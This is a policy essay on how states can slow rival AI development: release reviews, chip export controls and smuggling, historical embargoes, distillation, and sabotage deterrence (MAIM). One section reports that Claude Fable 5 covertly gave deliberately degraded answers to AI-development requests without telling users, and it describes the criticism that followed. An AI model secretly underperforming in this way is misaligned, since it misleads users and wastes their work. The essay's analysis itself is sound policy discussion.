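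If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The 1938 drug law had the same default, but Frances Kelsey kept restarting the review period. An NSA reviewer with too few staff or an inconclusive test would get at most one extension.

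## Withholding machines, chips and know-how

The American review can delay a model only if its developer submits it, and Chinese developers have no reason to submit theirs. A government can still slow a developer it doesn't control by withholding something the developer needs, such as chips, machines or technical knowledge. This is useful when the government can't measure the developer's strength, because a shortage of chips slows strong and weak developers alike.

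### When denial works

Denial is easiest when the input has few suppliers, since all of them have to refuse to sell. AI chips meet this condition. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Denial also works only if the actor would need years to develop a substitute and the defender can detect smuggling. Chips are easier to smuggle than EUV machines, because a server with eight AI chips fits in a van, while an EUV machine is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to run it.

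Suppose an actor needs 100 units of computing power for its next model and already has 20. Each month it makes 2 units and buys 6 abroad, so it will be ready in ten months. If the defender stops the sales but smugglers still bring in 2 units a month, the actor will need 20 months, so the ban delays it by ten months.

If the actor secretly had 60 units in stock, it would have needed five months without the ban and would need ten with it, so the ban delays it by only five months. If it also makes 4 units a month instead of 2, the delay falls below three months. A defender who doesn't know the actor's stockpile or home production can therefore be sure that a ban causes some delay, but not whether the delay will be about three months or most of a year. The ban also changes the stockpile and home production, because actors stock up when they expect a ban and build factories afterwards.

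Better training methods also limit the delay. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024, an actor with half as many chips reaches that performance about eight months later, and one with a quarter as many about 16 months later. By this rule of thumb, the defender can estimate the delay without knowing the actor's present strength, but it still has to know what share of the actor's chips it has removed.

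### Britain's textile machines

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial technology at home. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Under an Irish law of 1785, anyone who persuaded a textile worker to emigrate faced a £500 fine and a year in prison.

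Foreigners got around the laws mainly by hiring people. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, who came from near Manchester, spent decades recruiting English workers for the French government. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French agents visited English workshops and offered workers high wages. Some French employers later sent these workers back to England to get the latest machines and recruit others.

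Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, decided to leave England after reading that Pennsylvania had rewarded a builder of textile machinery. He sailed for the United States in 1789, and by the end of 1790 he had a mill in Rhode Island spinning cotton on machines like Richard Arkwright's. Arkwright had patented his spinning frame in England in 1769, so the United States was about 21 years behind.

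Machines were much less useful without skilled people. In 1783 a spinning mule, then one of the most advanced British machines, reached Philadelphia, but the local mechanic couldn't assemble it. In 1790 William Pollard sought an American patent for a spinning frame based on Arkwright's. Jeremy notes that the frame apparently had two pairs of rollers instead of four, which would have seriously limited its performance.

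British experts disagreed about what foreigners needed to copy British machines. In the 1820s London engineers led by Henry Maudslay told Parliament that the French needed only drawings from encyclopaedias to copy the new machines, which, if true, would have made the export ban nearly pointless. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow replied that even a model would not be enough and the French would need a full-sized machine. Jeremy thinks Maudslay probably overestimated foreign rivals because he judged them by his own workshop, which had far better metal-cutting tools.

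Britain let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 but controlled machinery exports until 1843. Between those years, a mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine there that he could not legally have shipped. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) finds that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity.

The laws can't explain the whole 21-year lag. The United States was at war with Britain for eight of those years and had little capital and few mechanics. The next big transfer, the power loom, was quicker. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, studied British looms in 1810–11, and his company was running its own in Massachusetts within about four years. By then the country had mechanics who could build a complicated machine from a description, so keeping workers in Britain was less effective at protecting British technology.

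### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export bans through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1950 to 1994. Its purpose was to gain lead time. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports*, which argued for stricter rules in the 1980s, describes the aim as slowing the transfer of sensitive goods even if nobody could stop it.

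No treaty bound the members of the Cold War export control group. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only the United States, out of 17 countries, controlled what happened to goods after their first sale abroad. Some members openly ignored the rules, and the early lists even included typewriters. The IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* adds that the United States set far tighter limits than its allies, who cared more about trade.

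These differences led to open disputes. After China entered the Korean War, the allies applied stricter rules to it than to the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the stricter rules in 1957. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave up within five months.

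A lot of technology leaked. Soviet documents that a KGB officer passed to France show that the Soviet collection programme met more than 3,500 requests from industry for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* reports that, by Soviet estimates, about 70% of the items were under export control. That is a share of the items collected, not of all controlled technology. Because spies concentrate on what their country can't buy, one would also expect a high share if the control lists covered the right goods.

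The length of the Soviet lag in computing is easier to establish than CoCom's share in causing it. IBM delivered its first System/360 computers in 1965, and the Soviet bloc began producing copies around 1972. Some of that delay came from central planning and poor manufacturing, which would have held back Soviet computing even without an embargo. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) finds that the Soviet government also changed its technology policy in response to changes in Western rules during the 1960s.

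Submarines present the same difficulty. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter propellers. When Soviet submarines became harder to hear, American officials blamed the sale, but the Soviet navy had started making them quieter before the machines arrived.

In July 1984 CoCom members agreed to allow the sale of more types of computers while banning the designs and know-how for making them, according to Tech Insider's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. This was sensible because a customer who can buy finished computers has less reason to build a computer industry, and buying them doesn't give it the means to make more.

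### American controls on AI chips

On October 7, 2022, the United States began restricting exports to China of its most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. President Joe Biden's officials had settled on chips as the best chokepoint for slowing Chinese AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The controls also reach many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, which gives Washington a power over third countries that CoCom never had. The rules have changed often:

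| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts top AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | It adds the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under the first limits |
| December 2024 | It restricts high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need |
| January 2025 | Biden issues a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | President Trump's administration restricts the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed to comply |
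| May 2025 | It announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It allows the H20 again, and China then limits imports |
| January 2026 | It starts considering sales of the stronger H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | It restricts renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad |

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. Chinese buyers have to screen their own customers, and sales to China can't exceed half of what Nvidia ships to US customers. Beijing also restricted the chips, to encourage companies to buy Chinese ones. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

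*Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that by November about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of these and related chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. A forecast of China's computing power based only on American licences would have been far too high.

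### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of the direct evidence comes from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China. Journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000. Together with smaller cases, the allegations involve nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

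The total depends mainly on how much smuggling goes undetected. If 200,000 of those H100-equivalents reached China and investigators detect 80% of smuggling, the total is 250,000. If they detect 10%, it is 2 million. Epoch AI considered that whole range plausible. Its second estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their sales, had a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the estimate based on diversion cases.

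By Epoch AI's figures, legal imports and domestic production had given China roughly another 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Its total at the end of 2025 was therefore between 1.5 million and 2.8 million, depending on how many chips were smuggled. ChinaTalk gives an even wider margin of error, considering its own estimate of China's computing power reliable only to within a factor of ten.

None of this includes rented chips. From about 2023, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours bought large numbers of advanced chips and rented computing time to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this appeared to be legal because the rules restricted sending chips to Chinese companies but didn't expressly mention renting them out. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress,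 an American think tank, that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

The rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a threshold, in the government's unit of chip performance, that works out to about 760 H100s. That is less than 1% of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site, so the rule covers any cluster big enough to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the commerce secretary saw a high risk of diversion there, according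 to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Renting out chips helps the defender in much the same way as keeping a model closed. The owner can see who the customer is and cut off access, whereas a smuggled chip can't be taken back. Closing the rental market could push some Chinese companies back to smugglers, leaving the US government with less information and no control. But the rented chips were newer and more powerful than anything China could buy legally, so leaving the market open would have given up much of the delay.

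Developers seem to have trained well-known models on some of those chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical traces in Chinese open-weight models. The traces suggest that the models' developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never approved for China. They can't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

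### The gap in chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are weaker, so their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million for Nvidia's chips. Huawei's best chip does about half as many calculations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

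The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Chinese factories make so little of it that Huawei designed half of its 2026 chips around a slower kind. Roughly another third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 ban or got through smugglers. Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

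Public estimates have already understated Huawei's chip output once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tested a scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. Even in that scenario, the Council put Huawei at only 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. An error of a factor of two in Huawei's output therefore has very little bearing on whether it will overtake Nvidia, though it matters a lot for forecasting Chinese models.

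### The gap in models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the chip figures. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. A few weeks later Artificial Analysis, a testing company, found a much wider gap, with 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gaps in test scores depend heavily on how hard the test is, so the lag in months is a better guide for planning a delay.

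The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that the lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. By the eight-month rule of thumb, a developer that lost a quarter of its computing power would be set back by a little over three months, so the new rental rule could plausibly account for much of the increase. But American companies released stronger models in the same weeks and made their models harder to copy, which would also have widened the gap.

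Much of the gap would exist without the controls. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese developers also have much less money. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The controls may have caused part of that difference, since a company that can't buy chips has less reason to raise money for them. But American models were already ahead in 2023, when Chinese companies could still legally buy Nvidia's H800, a slightly limited version of the H100.

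How much of the seven-month lag the controls explain depends on how much computing power Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. For a rough estimate, suppose a Chinese developer has an eighth of the American leader's computing power, which is three halvings, and that copying and published research shorten every part of the lag equally. If the developer could have afforded a quarter of the leader's computing power without controls, the controls caused one of the three halvings and account for a third of the lag, or a little over two months. If it could have afforded half, the controls caused two halvings and account for nearly five months. Alibaba's planned annual spending is about a fifth of Microsoft's, which is closer to the first case.

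### Did the controls hasten a rival industry?

The main argument for the controls is that they limit China's chip production. China can't buy EUV machines, so its factories have to print fine circuits in many steps on older equipment, which raises costs and ruins more chips. In June 2026 testimony in favour of the controls, Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 1–2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States that year. If AI becomes most dangerous before 2030, the controls would only need to keep China short of chips until then.

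Chan agrees that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but thinks they may speed up China's chip industry over the longer term. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese companies had 41% of it. China is also developing its own chipmaking machines. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though commercial use is probably years away. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to replace them.

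The H200 episode counts against Sacks's argument. When Washington offered better chips, Beijing kept most of them out to protect its own manufacturers. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about two thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026. In 2014, eight years before the main controls, China had also set a goal of leading the chip industry by 2030. Selling it more chips now would therefore probably not end its drive for self-sufficiency, though the controls of 2019–2023 may be why Beijing became so determined.

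On balance, the controls have delayed China's models by a few months and its chip production by several years, but some of their drawbacks will appear in the 2030s. One is that once China can make enough good chips, the United States will no longer be able to slow it by withholding them, even if it then has much stronger evidence of danger.

The gain also depends on how Americans use the time. Amodei wants a larger lead so that American companies can slow down for safety work. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead seems large enough, the controls delay China without giving safety researchers more time.

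### Training on another model's answers

Chinese developers can make up for some of their missing chips through distillation. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes much less computing power than having a model discover good answers by trial and error.

American companies' terms of use forbid training rival models on their models' answers, but the companies find this hard to stop because those answers are the product they sell. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have.

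A developer that relies on distillation stays behind, because it can't start until the stronger model is available. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The models imitated its style well enough to impress human raters but improved little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. Someone judging a distilled model by its style could overestimate its developer. Chan also thinks distillation can't fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories, and points to their original work, such as DeepSeek's method for processing long texts with less computing power.

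A developer can make distillation harder by detecting groups of related accounts or by hiding the model's reasoning, since a student model learns more from the reasoning than from the final answer. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with hidden reasoning. But hiding the reasoning also removes a way for users and outside researchers to check how the model reached its answer.

### Fable 5's limits on AI development

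When Anthropic released Fable 5, it tried to withhold the model's help with building rival models. If the system detected a request about advanced AI development, such as designing the infrastructure to train a large model, it deliberately gave a weaker answer. It did not notify users when it did this, although it did notify them when it passed requests about hacking or biology to a less capable model.

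Anthropic disclosed the limits on Claude Fable 5 in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic argued that they would keep the model from speeding up the developers most willing to break the company's terms.

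A hidden limit can delay a rival more than an open refusal. A developer who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or switch to another model, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may spend days acting on it. An honest researcher whose request the system has misclassified can lose the same time, and won't know to complain. Anthropic had given up much of the advantage by publishing the policy, because serious rivals could now check Fable 5's answers against another model's. Other users had to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate.

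Even people who usually sympathise with Anthropic reacted harshly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the suspicion that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, warning that users might see more mistaken restrictions while it refined the filters.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for AI research while hindering others. Making the limits visible did not answer this objection. Such limits make rivals take longer to catch up but don't slow the leader. They make the world safer only if the leader uses its longer lead for safety work, and outsiders have little way to check whether it does.

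## Sabotage and the threat of sabotage

If a state can't slow a rival by refusing to sell it chips, it can damage the rival's AI programme or threaten to do so. A mistaken attack by the defender can start a war, so misjudging the actor's strength is far more dangerous here than with export controls or a delayed release. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear programmes, which states have attacked several times.

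### Why a defender may strike the wrong programme

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, analyse bargaining between two states. The first can invest in weapons that would strengthen its position later. The second gets an imperfect signal of whether the first has invested, then either attacks or makes an offer. If the second state can see the investment perfectly, there is peace, because the first knows that arming would bring an attack. If the first state can hide the investment, it may try to finish the weapons before its rival finds out.

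Suppose, in a simplified version, that the actor gains 50 from finished weapons and the defender loses 100. The actor loses 5 by arming. An attack destroys the programme, and each side loses 20. If the actor arms, the defender finds proof half the time and then attacks.

The defender's choice is hardest when it has found no proof of arming. If it never attacks without proof, the actor's expected payoff from arming is 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 10, so the actor arms. If it always attacks, the actor gains nothing by arming, so the attack has nothing to prevent. In equilibrium both sides randomize. The actor arms a third of the time, and a defender without proof attacks two thirds of the time. Four in five of the attacks made without proof hit a state that isn't arming.

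If attacking lowered the defender's payoff by only 10, the actor would arm less often, about 18% of the time. But the defender would attack on a 10% chance that the actor was arming, so nine in ten attacks without proof would hit an actor that wasn't. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that, in general, the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to use it against a country that isn't arming. Their main example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq.

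*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) adds the question of when to strike. In its model, a nuclear programme's progress depends partly on luck, and a rival can't observe it perfectly. Without a deal, the rival waits until a weapon seems imminent and then attacks. It may attack a programme that has made little progress, or it may learn of the weapon too late. Once the weapon exists, the rival makes concessions instead of attacking.

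Waiting is riskier for a rival when a programme's last stage is short. Suppose a programme in its last stage has a 10% chance of finishing each month, and its rival has a 30% chance each month of noticing that this stage has begun. The programme then has a 27% chance of finishing before the rival can act. If the programme's monthly chance of finishing doubles to 20%, the chance that it finishes first rises to 45%.

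A strong programme may also look less alarming than a weak one, because it has the money and skill to hide. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be close to success or far from it, and its programme looks alarming 40% of the time if the rival is close and 50% of the time if it is far. A defender that attacks every alarming programme misses 60% of the strong ones, and 56% of its attacks hit weak ones. Weak states can also look alarming for unrelated reasons. Before 2003, Saddam Hussein had no nuclear weapons programme left but still obstructed inspectors, partly because they might have revealed where his other weapons were.

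### Norwegian heavy water

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Allied leaders feared during the war that Germany was ahead in building a bomb. German reactor research depended on heavy water from a plant at Vemork in Norway, the only large source in Europe. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos destroyed the production equipment and about 500 kilograms of heavy water. The Germans repaired the plant within months. American bombers attacked it in November, killing about 20 civilians, and the Germans decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people.

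Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe, then found out how strong Germany's nuclear programme had been. Papers it seized in Strasbourg in November 1944 showed that the programme was still at an early experimental stage. In April 1945 the mission reached a small reactor at Haigerloch that had never sustained a chain reaction. German officials had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would take too long to affect the war.

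Kurt Diebner, one of the programme's leading physicists, later blamed the loss of Norwegian heavy water for the failure to get a reactor working, so the raids probably delayed the reactor. They can't have delayed a bomb by much, since Germany had no industrial project to build one. Given what the Allies knew in early 1943, the commando raid was still a sensible precaution. It required few resources, and it didn't risk starting a war because the Allies were already fighting Germany.

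### Osirak

Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, on June 7, 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government believed the reactor would give Iraq atomic bombs within a few years, and it gave that fear more weight than inspectors' assurances. The attack killed ten Iraqis and a French technician, and the reactor never operated.

Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French staff and international inspectors would have been watching it. In a 2011 article based on Iraqi documents and interviews with Iraqi scientists, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without a firm plan or an organisation to carry it out. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium, and the nuclear workforce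 grew from hundreds to several thousand.

The raid closed one route to a nuclear weapon, and its defenders argue that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But on Braut-Hegghammer's evidence, Iraq would have struggled to use that route under inspection, and the attack pushed it towards a route that foreigners couldn't see. When the United States and its allies began bombing Iraq in January 1991, their target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty. The war and the inspections that followed ended the programme before it produced a weapon.

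### Stuxnet

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in 2003, but that it could probably have enough highly enriched uranium for one between 2010 and 2015.

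The Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025). Officials in President Obama's administration estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka used inspectors' figures to argue that Iran's enrichment capacity had kept growing. She also argued that the attack may have helped Iran by teaching it to protect its plants.

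After losing 11% of its machines, Iran would need about 13.5 months to do 12 months of enrichment. An 18-month delay would require much larger indirect losses, for example if Iran postponed installing new machines while engineers looked for the fault. Those losses are possible, but nobody outside Iran knows how quickly the country would otherwise have expanded enrichment. The low estimate fits the public evidence better.

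### The 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on June 13, 2025, and American bombers hit the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have a weapon within months or a year. In March the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building one.

President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main nuclear sites. A preliminary, low-confidence assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The CIA's director said that rebuilding several key sites would take years, and in July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

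These estimates partly measure different things. Rebuilding a large enrichment plant takes much longer than setting up a few centrifuges in a hidden workshop, and the workshop might be enough if Iran still had its uranium. The agency calculated that Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July, and in November they still could not verify where the material was. The strikes had destroyed a lot of equipment but left other countries less sure what remained. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

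### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the threat of sabotage to AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed about to succeed, and knowing this, no state would try to gain sole control. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The paper partly forecasts what states will do anyway and partly proposes how to make the arrangement safer.

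Each side has to be able to see the other's most advanced work. Chips and large data centres are the easiest things to observe, and spies can follow what a developer's scientists are doing. The projects also have to remain vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that they are, because leading data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply depends on a few companies.

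A state would escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, and would consider physical attacks on data centres only if those failed. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre serving ordinary customers.

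The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without facing devastating retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that MAIM differs because the sabotage comes before the rival succeeds and does not depend on retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The comparison with attacks on Iran's nuclear program is less encouraging than its proponents suggest. Iran had no nuclear weapons and only a handful of known enrichment sites, and international inspectors had monitored it for decades, yet the attackers still lost track of its most important nuclear material. China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and an attacker would have many more sites to watch in either country.

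### When would a state know to act?

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems carry out AI research without people. The worry is sensible, but a recursion would be hard to detect from abroad. Even with inside access, METR could not say in October 2026 whether Anthropic's progress had doubled, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have much less access.

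In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold points out that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress when better methods can replace them. American officials said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025. At least a dozen American laboratories were developing leading models, some at several sites, so a foreign service would have to watch many places at once. Each side would have a reason to spread false information that made it look weaker, and spying to monitor a project would be hard to tell from an attempt to copy it.

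Arnold gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, which American officials mistake for a dash to superintelligence. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance of such a dash in a given year, and that a sign like this appears in 80% of real dashes and in 20% of years without one. After seeing the sign, they should put the chance at 17%, so about five out of six attacks based on it would be responses to false alarms.

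Attacking would still be justified under the 4.8% threshold from the approval-gate example, but that threshold assumes that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm that leads to war between nuclear powers could be as bad as a miss, which would raise the threshold to 50%. However, the more a state fears a rival's superintelligence, the less weight its leaders will give to the harm of such a war.

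MIRI adds that a rival can approach a red line gradually, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and there is no agreement on how much would count as a recursion. Demanding inspections doesn't easily solve this. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them, but MIRI notes that a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it would need inspections to detect them.

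Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without precise limits. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. This reasoning is sound for deliberate attacks on a power grid, because everyone would notice the results. But automated research has no comparably obvious event, and even the developer may be unsure when it crosses the line.

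They also think most forecasts leave months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would be long enough to intervene. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives a more exact condition, which is that states must be able to detect and respond to dangerous work faster than a rival can finish it in secret. If detection takes three months and a response takes another two, states can stop a rival that needs six months but not one that needs four. The paper suggests making secret development take longer by dismantling data centres and chip factories, which would require an agreement.

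### Would sabotage stop the project?

Sabotage usually delays AI work without ending it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if someone damages it, they lose only the time since an earlier copy. MIRI's essay describes exercises in which people playing the American and Chinese governments sabotaged each other's projects. Both projects continued, but more slowly. The essay's author had not seen a game in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, halted development. Games are weak evidence about real governments, but sabotage at Natanz had a similar result.

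In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. He works at RAND, an American research organisation, where he and two colleagues wrote an earlier critique of MAIM. He thinks MAIM would leave both sides on a hair trigger, each studying the other's AI work for signs of a breakthrough. The threat could also make a state hurry, in the hope of reaching superintelligence before an attack and using it to prevent one.

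Tan reaches a related result with a formal model of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks. In the model, the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't make either side wait longer, whereas in a nuclear standoff the prospect of a more destructive war makes both sides more reluctant to strike first. The loser of the AGI race can't retaliate, and waiting doesn't make the disaster less likely. The result depends on Tan's assumption that the winner dominates completely.

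Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage may not stop a determined state, but they think it would still help. The state would have to spend money protecting its projects, which would slow them, and it would learn from early, limited attacks which kinds of research others would not tolerate. If it hid and fortified everything anyway, other states would have better evidence of its intentions. They also argue that fear, poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

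The proposal to deter rival AI projects by threatening sabotage doesn't create the temptation to attack. But it asks states to prepare attacks and forgo some protection of their own projects, which makes it easier to act on a false alarm. A state could raise such an alarm by fortifying its laboratories, even though it may only be protecting them from thieves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes an awkward compromise in which security must be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let a rival government see in and interfere.

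Covert sabotage may not remain a workable compromise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which prefers deterrence to a race, warns that AI may make projects much harder to sabotage covertly. A state could then threaten only missile strikes, which might hit the wrong data centre if its rival had moved the work elsewhere. Repeated covert attacks also make sabotage harder, since each one shows the target what to repair.

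### How likely are such attacks?

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the forecast into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The three estimates are personal judgements, and lowering each by ten points would give 15%, while raising each by ten would give 39%.

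Some political scientists would lower the first figure. James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that superintelligent planning could not guarantee the destruction of a well-hidden nuclear arsenal, because nobody can test such an attack in advance. A state that came second would therefore be very hard to conquer, and would have less reason to start a war to avoid coming second. In the same volume, Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so they might attack because they feared a capability that didn't exist.

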